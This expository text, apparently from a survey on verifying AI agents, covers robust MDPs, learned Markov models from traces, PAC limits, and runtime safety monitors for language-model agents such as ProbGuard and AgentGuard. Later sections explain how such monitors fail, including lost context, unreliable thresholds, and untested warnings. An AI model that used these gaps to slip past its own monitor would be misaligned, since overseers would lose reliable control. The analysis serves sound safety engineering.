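In other cases, several probabilities depend on one unknown quantity. If only one company treats its water, suppose the quality rises from normal to high with probability $0.5 + x$ and stays high with probability $0.75 - x$, where $x$ lies between 0 and 0.25. From normal quality, a company acting alone then ensures high quality two steps later with probability at least

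$$(0.5 + x)(0.75 - x) \geq 0.375.$$

If the two probabilities could vary independently over the same ranges, both could be 0.5 at once, and the bound would drop to 0.25. Shared parameters therefore give stronger guarantees when the errors really are connected, but they make the problem harder:

| What may vary | Reaching a target, under all policies of an MDP | Full PATL, with bounded memory |
|---|---|---|
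| every probability, by up to $\varepsilon$ | P | $\Sigma_2^{\mathrm{P}}$ |
| a fixed number of shared parameters | NP ∩ co-NP | $\Sigma_2^{\mathrm{P}}$ |
| any number of shared parameters | $\forall\mathbb{R}$ | $\Sigma_3^{\mathbb{R}}$ |

P is the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms. $\Sigma_2^{\mathrm{P}}$ contains the problems that a nondeterministic machine could solve in polynomial time if it could call a solver for NP problems. Problems in $\forall\mathbb{R}$ can be reduced to deciding whether a formula about polynomials is true for all real values of its variables. For $\Sigma_3^{\mathbb{R}}$, the variables are split into three groups, and the question is whether there are real values for the first group such that, for all real values of the second, there are real values for the third that make the formula true.

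All the entries in the table are upper bounds. Berthon and colleagues leave matching lower bounds open, so some of the problems may be easier than these bounds. The two $\Sigma_2^{\mathrm{P}}$ results also require the coalition's policies to be deterministic. There is no implementation yet, and Berthon and colleagues consider it too early to expect practical robust methods for several agents.

"Robust" can have two meanings here. The paper's introduction describes policies that work despite the perturbations, which suggests one policy for all admissible probabilities. The formal definition requires the formula to hold in every perturbed system, so, read literally, it allows a different policy in each. The difference matters if a robot can choose between two lanes that succeed with probabilities $0.5 + x$ and $0.5 - x$, where $x$ is between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. For every $x$, at least one lane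 succeeds with probability at least 0.5, but which lane depends on the sign of $x$. An engineer who has to install one deterministic program without knowing $x$ therefore needs a policy that is robust in the first sense.

These perturbations change only the probabilities. Robust ATL, a 2023 logic that Berthon and colleagues discuss as related work, instead describes what a coalition can achieve if a temporal assumption about the environment fails at some moments. A later version adds probabilities.

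### How memory multiplies the state space

To model the robot that takes turns, one extra bit was enough. If every agent has a memory of its own, the joint state has to include all of them. With $n$ robots that each have $s$ positions and $m$ memory modes, the joint model has up to $(s \cdot m)^n$ states. For ten positions, this gives:

| Robots | No memory | One bit each | Three bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
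| 1 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 6,400 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 3,200,000 | 3,276,800,000 |
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{13}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{19}$ |

The amount of memory needed depends on details of behaviour that are easy to miss. If each of ten robots tracks turns with a single record for all its meetings, it needs one bit, and the ten bits together multiply the number of states by up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If each robot keeps a separate record for each of the other nine, it needs nine bits, and the factor rises to as much as $2^{90}$, or about $10^{27}$.

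A recurrent neural network carries its memory from one step to the next as a list of real numbers, called its hidden state. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) verifies systems of several such networks, and each state of its model consists of the environment's state and the hidden states of all the agents. In the largest experiment, each of four agents has two recurrent layers of eight units, so the joint hidden state contains 64 real numbers. Even if a checker distinguished only between zero and positive values, there would be $2^{64}$ combinations.

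Since nobody can list these states, Hosseini and colleagues describe them with linear inequalities. Their environment model is nondeterministic and has no probabilities, so the method cannot compute how often a failure occurs. Verification is decidable for LTL formulas with a step limit but undecidable for LTL in general.

For formulas with a step limit, the program combines two methods. The first computes an interval for each number at every step, which is fast but can give intervals that are far too wide. In a small example network, the upper bound on the output rises from 1 to 2 to 3 over three steps, although the true output is always 0. The second method encodes the steps exactly as an optimisation problem and uses the intervals to simplify it. For properties without a step limit, the program can look for an invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step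 leaves. If every state in the set is safe, the system is safe forever. To refute a claim that the system eventually reaches a goal, the program looks for a run that returns to an earlier state without reaching the goal, since the system could repeat that loop forever.

Most of the experiments have a single agent. In one, a network balances a pole on a cart, and the property to verify is that the pole always stays within a given angle and the cart stays near the centre. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units, the program proved this for all four angles, in 5 to 12 seconds each. For a single layer of 32 units, two of the four checks exceeded the 10,000-second limit. The proofs apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart's motion, because the exact equations contain trigonometric functions. On a lunar lander, checking the tightest angle bound after ten steps took 396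 seconds, compared with 1,392 for the earlier exact method.

In the experiments with several agents, two or four networks move around a plane and try to cover an equal number of landmarks. With step limits from 0 to 9, Hosseini and colleagues checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and whether it keeps returning to one. The running time grew almost exponentially with the limit.

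## Can a Markov model learned from traces support temporal guarantees about AI agents?

The models discussed so far came from a manual, a program or a set of trained networks. Other agents are built on a large language model, a neural network that produces text and can pick actions by naming them. Nobody can write down the transition probabilities for such an agent in advance, so several recent tools estimate them from traces, which are logs of its runs, and pass the learned model to a model checker. How well the result applies to the real agent depends on the property being checked, the amount of data and how much of the past the model's states record.

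### One in a million

Suppose engineers log 100,000 steps of the delivery robot and see no collision. If they estimate each transition probability by its observed frequency, the learned chain contains no collisions, so "never a collision" holds on it with probability 1. But if the real robot collides with probability one in a million per step, it will eventually collide, and the true probability of "never a collision" is 0. The engineers can't detect this from the log, because at this rate about 90% of 100,000-step logs contain no collision.

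Over 1,000 steps, the same mistake hardly matters, since the true risk is about 0.1% and the learned chain gives 0. In general, if the learned chain misplaces at most $\eta$ of the probability in each state, its error for any event that depends only on the first $k$ steps is at most $k\eta$. The log can also be used to bound the risk over a fixed number of steps. If the collision rate is constant, 100,000 steps without a collision rule out rates above about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, so the risk over the next 1,000 steps is at most about 3%, but the log gives no such bound for an endless run.

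A learned chain can also give the wrong probability for an unbounded property when it has all the right transitions but slightly wrong transition probabilities. Suppose that at each step a barrier opens with probability 0.001, jams permanently with probability 0.001, and otherwise stays down. It eventually opens with probability 0.5. If the learned chain has 0.0005 for opening and 0.0015 for jamming, it gives 0.25. The same two errors of 0.0005 would matter little if the barrier opened and jammed with probability 0.2 each, because the learned chain would then give 0.499. Small errors have a large effect when the chain spends a long time in states where the outcome is still undecided.

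*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses a theorem that measures this effect with a conditioning number $B$. The error in the probability of reaching a set of states is at most $B$ times the largest error in any transition probability. The theorem requires the learned chain to have the same possible transitions as the real one, so it covers the slow barrier but not the overlooked collision.

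### Which properties allow a guarantee

A guarantee for a learned model is usually "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sampling of the traces, the error is at most $\varepsilon$. If the property is fixed in advance and every run satisfies or violates it within a known number of steps, it is enough to count successes in $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ independent runs. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ that is 185 runs, and for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the same $\delta$ it is 18,445.

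A model checker can check many properties of a learned chain, and a single bound can cover all those written in computation tree logic (CTL). CTL resembles PCTL but has the operators "on all paths" and "on some path" in place of probabilities. Whether a CTL formula holds in a state doesn't depend on the values of the transition probabilities, only on which transitions exist. A learner who knows the latter can identify exactly which states satisfy each formula, and has to estimate only the probability of reaching one such set of states through another. A finite chain has finitely many pairs of these sets, so one finite data set can cover them all.

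A small error in a learned transition probability can change whether a PCTL formula is true. If the barrier opens at the next step with probability exactly 0.5, then $\mathsf{P}_{\geq 0.5}[\mathsf{X}\,\text{open}]$ is true, but it is false on a learned chain where that probability is 0.4999. The probability of a larger formula that contains this one can then change from 1 to 0.

No finite amount of data gives a uniform error bound for all LTL formulas either. Suppose the real robot turns left at a junction with probability 0.5, and the learned chain has 0.501. The statement that fewer than 50.05% of the first ten million turns are left turns has probability above 0.999 for the real robot and below 0.001 on the learned chain. LTL can express this statement because it concerns finitely many steps, though the formula is enormous. If the chain's error is smaller, a longer formula has the same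 effect. A verifier can still bound the error for one LTL formula chosen in advance by examining the product of the chain and the formula's automaton.

### Learning a policy for a temporal goal

Reinforcement learning faces a similar limit, since the agent must find a good policy without knowing the MDP's probabilities. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula can have a PAC guarantee for all MDPs, with a number of samples polynomial in the size of the MDP, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$, only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula holds. "Open within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually open" and "never jammed" do not.

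Their argument carries over to a barrier with two buttons. Each press of one button opens the barrier with probability $p$, each press of the other jams it for good with probability $p$, and otherwise nothing happens. The robot doesn't know which button is which. As long as nothing has happened, it can only guess, and $N$ presses go by without any effect with probability $(1-p)^N$. Any algorithm that finds a near-optimal policy with probability at least $1-\delta$ therefore needs at least

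$$N \geq \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For $\delta = 0.1$ this is 16 samples if $p = 0.1$, 1,609 if $p = 0.001$ and 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since the robot doesn't know $p$, it never knows whether it has tried often enough. A simulator that lets the learner try any action in any state does not help.

A deadline removes the problem because a wrong guess then barely lowers the probability of success. If $p$ is one in a million, the right button opens the barrier within 100 presses with probability about 0.0001, and the wrong one never opens it. Without a deadline, the right button eventually opens the barrier with probability 1, however small $p$ is, so a wrong guess lowers the probability of success from 1 to 0.

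Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on this kind of example, varying $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. The number needed to find a near-optimal policy nine times out of ten rose steeply as $p$ fell.

Proposed remedies include a finite deadline, a weaker objective that resembles LTL, and extra knowledge about the environment, such as its smallest transition probability. Another example of such knowledge is the $\varepsilon$-recurrence time in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023). It gives a run length $T$ after which one can classify runs as satisfying or violating the formula with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Sampling runs of length $T$ from a Markov chain then estimates the true probability to within $2\varepsilon$. But $T$ must be known independently of the samples. This matches the earlier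 result that a finite MDP can guarantee "eventually" only by fixing a minimum rate.

### What ranges of probabilities repair

A modeller can give each transition probability a range instead of a single estimate. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) defines such an interval MDP by a lower and an upper limit for every state, action and next state. The environment may follow any distribution within these limits. Interval MDPs are a special case of robust MDPs, which have a set of possible transition probabilities. Interval MDPs are rectangular, meaning that the distribution used for one state and action does not restrict which can be used for another.

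A checker finds the worst case by running the usual recursion and picking the worst permitted distribution in each round. Suppose the barrier opens with probability 0.3 to 0.6, stays down with probability 0.3 to 0.6 and jams with probability 0 to 0.1. The value is 1 if the barrier opens and 0 if it jams. If it stays down, the value in the current round is 0.5. The lower limits account for 0.6 of the probability, and the checker assigns the remaining 0.4 to the worst outcomes first, so jamming gets 0.1 and staying down gets another 0.3. The worst value is $0.3 \cdot 1 + 0.6 \cdot 0.5 + 0.1 \cdot 0 = 0.6$.

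Using ranges for the probabilities makes the result reflect the amount of data. For the robot with 100,000 steps in its log, the collision probability per step is between 0 and 3 in 100,000. The probability of 1,000 safe steps is then between 0.97 and 1, while the probability of staying safe forever is between 0 and 1. The last range is useless, but the data don't justify anything narrower, including the plain estimate of 1.

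Some definitions exclude this case. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) requires every transition either to be absent or to have a lower probability limit above zero, so that the standard algorithms stay tractable. The modeller must therefore decide whether a collision is possible at all. If they decide it is, even a lower limit of one in a billion makes the probability of staying safe forever 0.

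Giving a probability as a range does not correct a model that leaves out memory the agent's behavior depends on. For the robot that yields at every other meeting, treating 10,000 meetings as independent samples gives a yielding probability of about 0.486 to 0.514. In a model with one fixed probability in this range, the probability of two refusals in a row is between 0.236 and 0.264, although the true probability is 0. More data would only narrow that range around 0.25.

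To cover the hidden memory, a range must contain the probability of yielding after every possible history, and the environment may pick a new value from that range at each meeting. Here the two probabilities are 0 and 1, so the range must be the whole interval from 0 to 1, and the model no longer contains any information about how often yielding happens. The environment has become a second player in a game. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a longer introduction with the same main title, has a section on this link between rectangular robust MDPs and stochastic games.

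### ProbGuard: predicting violations from a learned chain

ProbGuard, first released as Pro2Guard, monitors an agent and intervenes when the predicted probability of staying safe is too low. An expert chooses a few predicates, and the abstract state is the list of their truth values. For a household agent that must not leave a lit stove unattended for too long, the predicates are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for at least the permitted time".

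ProbGuard counts transitions between abstract states in recorded traces and turns the counts into a Markov chain. If the traces contain $n_i$ steps out of state $i$, of which $n_{ij}$ lead to $j$, and the expert permits $k_i$ successors of $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat{P}(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}$$

for each permitted successor. The added 1, called Laplace smoothing, prevents the estimate from being zero just because no trace contains the transition. It can also create risks that nobody has observed. If the agent has left a state 30 times, has three permitted successors and has never moved to the unsafe one, the estimate for that move is 1/33. A task that passes through the state ten times then has a predicted risk of about 26%.

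The chain has no actions, because the agent's decisions and the world's responses are merged into one set of probabilities. At runtime, ProbGuard identifies the current abstract state and uses PRISM's probability that the run stays safe from there. If this probability is below a threshold $\theta$, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. For deadlines, ProbGuard uses the product construction with a countdown. In one traffic rule, a car at a green light with nothing in its way must start moving within ten seconds. One step lasts a tenth of a second, so the automaton needs 101 countdown states, plus one for "no deadline pending" and one for "violated".

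Wang and colleagues tested the method on Apollo, an autonomous driving system that does not use a language model. They learned each chain from 30 traces and measured how long before a violation the warning came, in seconds:

| Scenario and rule | $\theta = 0.3$ | $\theta = 0.5$ | $\theta = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| 2, stop at a red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
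| 3, no collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| 4, stop at a red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| 5, stop at a red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| 6, no collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| 7, give way in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warnings come from settings that are useless in practice. At $\theta = 0.7$ the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run, so its alarms did not distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones. At $\theta = 0.3$ there were no false alarms, and four of the seven warnings came more than six seconds ahead. But the warning in scenario 4 came only 0.01 seconds ahead, and the monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to compute its prediction.

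The household experiments used an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model by current standards, again with 30 traces per task. The first two columns of results are from Wang and colleagues. The last column gives the unsafe rate expected from cancelling runs at random until the completion rate fell to the same level.

| Intervention | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe, random cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
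| none | 40.63% | 59.38% | 40.63% |
| stop, $\theta = 0.3$ | 29.17% | 48.96% | 33.5% |
| stop, $\theta = 0.5$ | 21.35% | 41.14% | 28.1% |
| stop, $\theta = 0.7$ | 5.20% | 20.31% | 13.9% |
| stop, $\theta = 0.9$ | 2.60% | 10.42% | 7.1% |
| warn in the prompt, $\theta = 0.9$ | 14.07% | 47.74% | 32.7% |

The predictions are informative, since every setting beats random cancelling. Still, much of the safety at the strictest setting comes from stopping almost everything. Warning the agent works much better, because the agent can then change its plan and finish the task.

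These results are measurements without a PAC guarantee. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, Wang and colleagues calculate that a guarantee for a single reachability property requires between 185 and 1,016 traces. A uniform guarantee for the household chains requires between 530 and about 100,000. A uniform guarantee for driving is infeasible because the car stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of steps. This makes the conditioning number 10 to 100 million, and the required data grows with its square. They therefore give up the uniform guarantee for driving and use plain frequencies without smoothing. With thirty independent runs, a single probability can be estimated to within about 0.25 with 95% confidence. In their stove example, ProbGuard intervenes because a predicted probability of 0.86 is below the threshold of 0.9, but this difference of 0.04 is far smaller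 than the 0.25 margin of error.

### AgentGuard: an MDP that changes while the agent runs

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning an MDP instead of a chain and updating it as the agent works. The developer defines the states and actions in a configuration file and adds a logging call to the agent's code. A background program counts the observed transitions, updates the MDP and regularly passes it to the model checker Storm. If a result crosses a threshold, the program can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

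Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes bugs with 14 tools. The states are stages of the work, such as "understand the bug", "collect information" and "try to fix the bug", plus success and failure. The actions are tool calls. Koohestani suggests three queries: the maximum probability of success, the minimum expected number of cycles until the agent finishes, and the maximum probability that it never writes a fix. The paper is a proof of concept and reports no measurements for these queries.

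These queries don't describe RepairAgent's own behaviour, because a maximum or minimum over policies covers every way of choosing tools. In Koohestani's illustration, after forming a hypothesis the agent searches the code base with probability 0.75 and looks for similar calls with probability 0.25. If searching led to a fix with probability 0.4 and looking for similar calls did so with probability 0.8, the maximum probability of success would be 0.8, but this agent would succeed with probability $0.75 \cdot 0.4 + 0.25 \cdot 0.8 = 0.5$.

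The third query is even less informative, for the same reason that the minimum is 0 for a robot that may stay idle. If the tools allow endless reading of files, the maximum probability of never writing a fix is 1, no matter how often RepairAgent writes one in practice. Predicting what RepairAgent will do requires adding the observed tool frequencies, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain like ProbGuard's. The MDP is more useful for checking whether a different way of choosing tools could do better.

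Updating the model helps when the agent or its tasks change, but the program counts old and new behaviour together unless it discards old data. Koohestani mentions algorithms for changing environments but gives no error bound for the learned probabilities, which in an early report may be based on a handful of tool calls.

### Verifying the language model's decisions directly

If the environment's MDP is already known, the agent's behaviour does not have to be learned from traces. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, query the language model in every state it can reach. An encoder turns each state into a prompt, and a parser extracts an action from the model's answer. As in the earlier check of trained networks that act in turn, the program adds only the successors of the chosen action, and Storm checks the resulting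 Markov chain. A fixed random seed makes the same prompt always produce the same answer.

They tested five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. In Taxi, a car must not run out of fuel. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a slippery grid of 16 cells to a goal and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. In the stock market task, it must not go bankrupt. The table gives the probability of failure:

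| Policy | Taxi | Frozen Lake | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-r1:1.5b | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| llama3.2:3b | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| gemma3n:e4b | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| gemma3:4b | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| mistral:v0.3-7b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| trained with reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's 0 in Frozen Lake comes from an agent that never reaches the goal. Its chain has only four states, and the shortest route to the goal passes through seven cells. The four states and ten transitions fit a policy that always answers "up" in the top row, where the border blocks the move and slipping only carries the agent sideways. Like the robot that never makes a request, the agent is safe because it does nothing useful. A second query about reaching the goal would have revealed this.

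The probabilities are exact for the given environment, but they apply to the whole combination of language model, prompt, parser and seed, so they don't cover a deployed agent that samples its answers with other seeds. In Taxi, two of deepseek-r1:1.5b's answers contained no valid action for the parser to extract. The design allows a default action in such cases, and if the program uses one, that default is part of the verified policy.

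The policies are memoryless because each prompt describes only the current state. If the agent kept a transcript, the verifier would have to query it separately for every possible transcript. In Frozen Lake, a move has up to three outcomes, so there could be $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, transcripts of twenty moves. At one answer per second, the queries would take 110 years. Even without transcripts, deepseek-r1:1.5b took 15,276 seconds for the 17 states of Frozen Lake.

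### What a small state leaves out

A language-model agent acts on its whole context, which can include the user's instructions, earlier tool results and its own notes. An abstract state consisting of three truth values about a stove omits almost all of this. As in the models that use history as state, two contexts can share an abstract state without loss only if they lead to the same future probabilities.

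In 50 of 100 hypothetical runs of the household agent, the user mentions the stove before the agent leaves the kitchen, and the agent always returns in time. In the other 50, the user only asks for a parcel, and the agent never returns in time. Both kinds of run pass through the state "away, stove on". A chain learned from these runs gives a 0.5 probability of a timely return from this state, although the true probability is 1 for the first kind of run and 0 for the second. With $\theta = 0.3$ the monitor never intervenes, and with $\theta = 0.7$ it always intervenes.

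If a chain's transition probabilities are the plain frequencies in the traces, and every trace runs from the same start to success or failure, the chain's failure probability from the start always equals the fraction of traces that failed. This is because the traces enter each intermediate state as often as they leave it, so their counts solve the chain's equations. The two rates match even for an agent with a long memory, so the match is no evidence for the Markov property. The chain's predictions from intermediate states, which a monitor relies on, can still be badly wrong.

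In the stove example, the chain also cannot distinguish an agent that has been away for one minute from one that has been away for nine, because a single predicate records only whether the permitted time is over. The predicted probability of a timely return is therefore the same in both cases, although the danger grows with time. A countdown like the one in the traffic rules would fix this, but the conversation would still be missing, because a countdown adds only the information the rule needs and the agent's behaviour may depend on more than that.

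Wang and colleagues name the Markov assumption as a primary threat to the validity of their results and note that their PAC analysis doesn't cover errors from a poor abstraction. The analysis bounds the distance between the learned chain and the chain that unlimited data would produce. If the agent's behaviour in the abstract states isn't a Markov chain, even a chain learned from unlimited data gives the wrong predictions.

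### Testing the Markov assumption on traces

The simplest test of the Markov property splits the visits to an abstract state by what happened before and compares what happened next. Suppose the traces contain 200 visits to "away, stove on". The agent returns in time in 95 of the 100 visits that follow a reminder and in 60 of the 100 that don't. Under the Markov property, the two groups should differ only by chance. A chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts are from equal proportions, gives 35.1, well above the 5% limit of 3.84. The state therefore needs another bit to record whether there was a reminder.

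Thirty traces are rarely enough for such a test. If the agent returned in 14 of 15 cases with a reminder and 9 of 15 without, the proportions would be similar to those above, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, would give a p-value of 0.08. The test wouldn't reject the Markov property, but that wouldn't show that the reminder makes no difference.

A second test checks the monitor's predictions on fresh traces. Of the moments when it predicted a 0.8 probability of staying safe, about 80% should belong to runs that did stay safe. The tester should also check this separately for long and short conversations, early and late steps, or runs with and without tool errors, because a prediction can be correct on average but wrong in each group, as the prediction of 0.5 is in the example with 100 runs.

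With a language-model agent, the tester can also run a controlled experiment by keeping the abstract state fixed, changing one part of the context, such as an old tool result, and running the agent many times from there. This can show the effect of contexts that rarely occur in the recorded traces. The same experiment works for the policies that Gross and colleagues verified. The tester can present the same Frozen Lake cell in a fresh prompt and at the end of a long transcript, then compare the moves.

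A test can refute the Markov property, but it checks only the differences in history that the tester thought to compare. Comparing many differences also produces false alarms. With 32 abstract states and 32 possible predecessors for each, 1,024 tests at the 5% level would flag about 51 differences by chance, so the tester needs a stricter level and more data. Adding a bit to the state to account for a flagged difference can double the number of states and halve the data available for each.

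The monitor can also change the behaviour it predicts. ProbGuard learns its household chain from traces collected before deployment and doesn't update it. Once it adds a warning to the prompt, the agent's context contains text that may not appear in any of those traces. Predictions made after the first warning therefore need separate testing on runs that include warnings.

### Rules without probabilities

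Some temporal requirements on language-model agents can be checked without a learned model. Koohestani describes methods that check whether an agent follows a prescribed process. One, Formal-LLM, compiles planning constraints into a pushdown automaton that supervises the agent's plans. Another uses a finite automaton to enforce a fixed cycle of thought, action and observation. Koohestani objects that such methods cannot predict what an agent is likely to do within the rules.

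Many requirements, though, can be verified without that prediction. One example is the rule that an agent never makes a payment before the user has confirmed it. A verifier can treat every output of the language model as possible and check that the program around the model blocks all payments until a confirmation arrives. The unstructured environments for BDI agents treated perceptions in the same way. If the check succeeds, the rule holds for every language model and every conversation, as long as all payments go through that program. It still holds after an update to the language model, whereas a learned chain would need new traces.

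Without probabilities, a liveness property such as "every task eventually ends" fails because the language model may keep calling tools forever. The program can enforce a step limit, which replaces "eventually" with a deadline and guarantees that each task ends in success or in a reported failure. The limit can't guarantee that any task succeeds, but traces are the right evidence for how often tasks do.

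Engineers also don't need a prediction for the stove if the agent's software can control it. A timer that switches the stove off after nine minutes meets a ten-minute limit whatever the agent remembers, provided the switch works. Engineers can estimate how often the switch fails by testing it, without a model of the agent.
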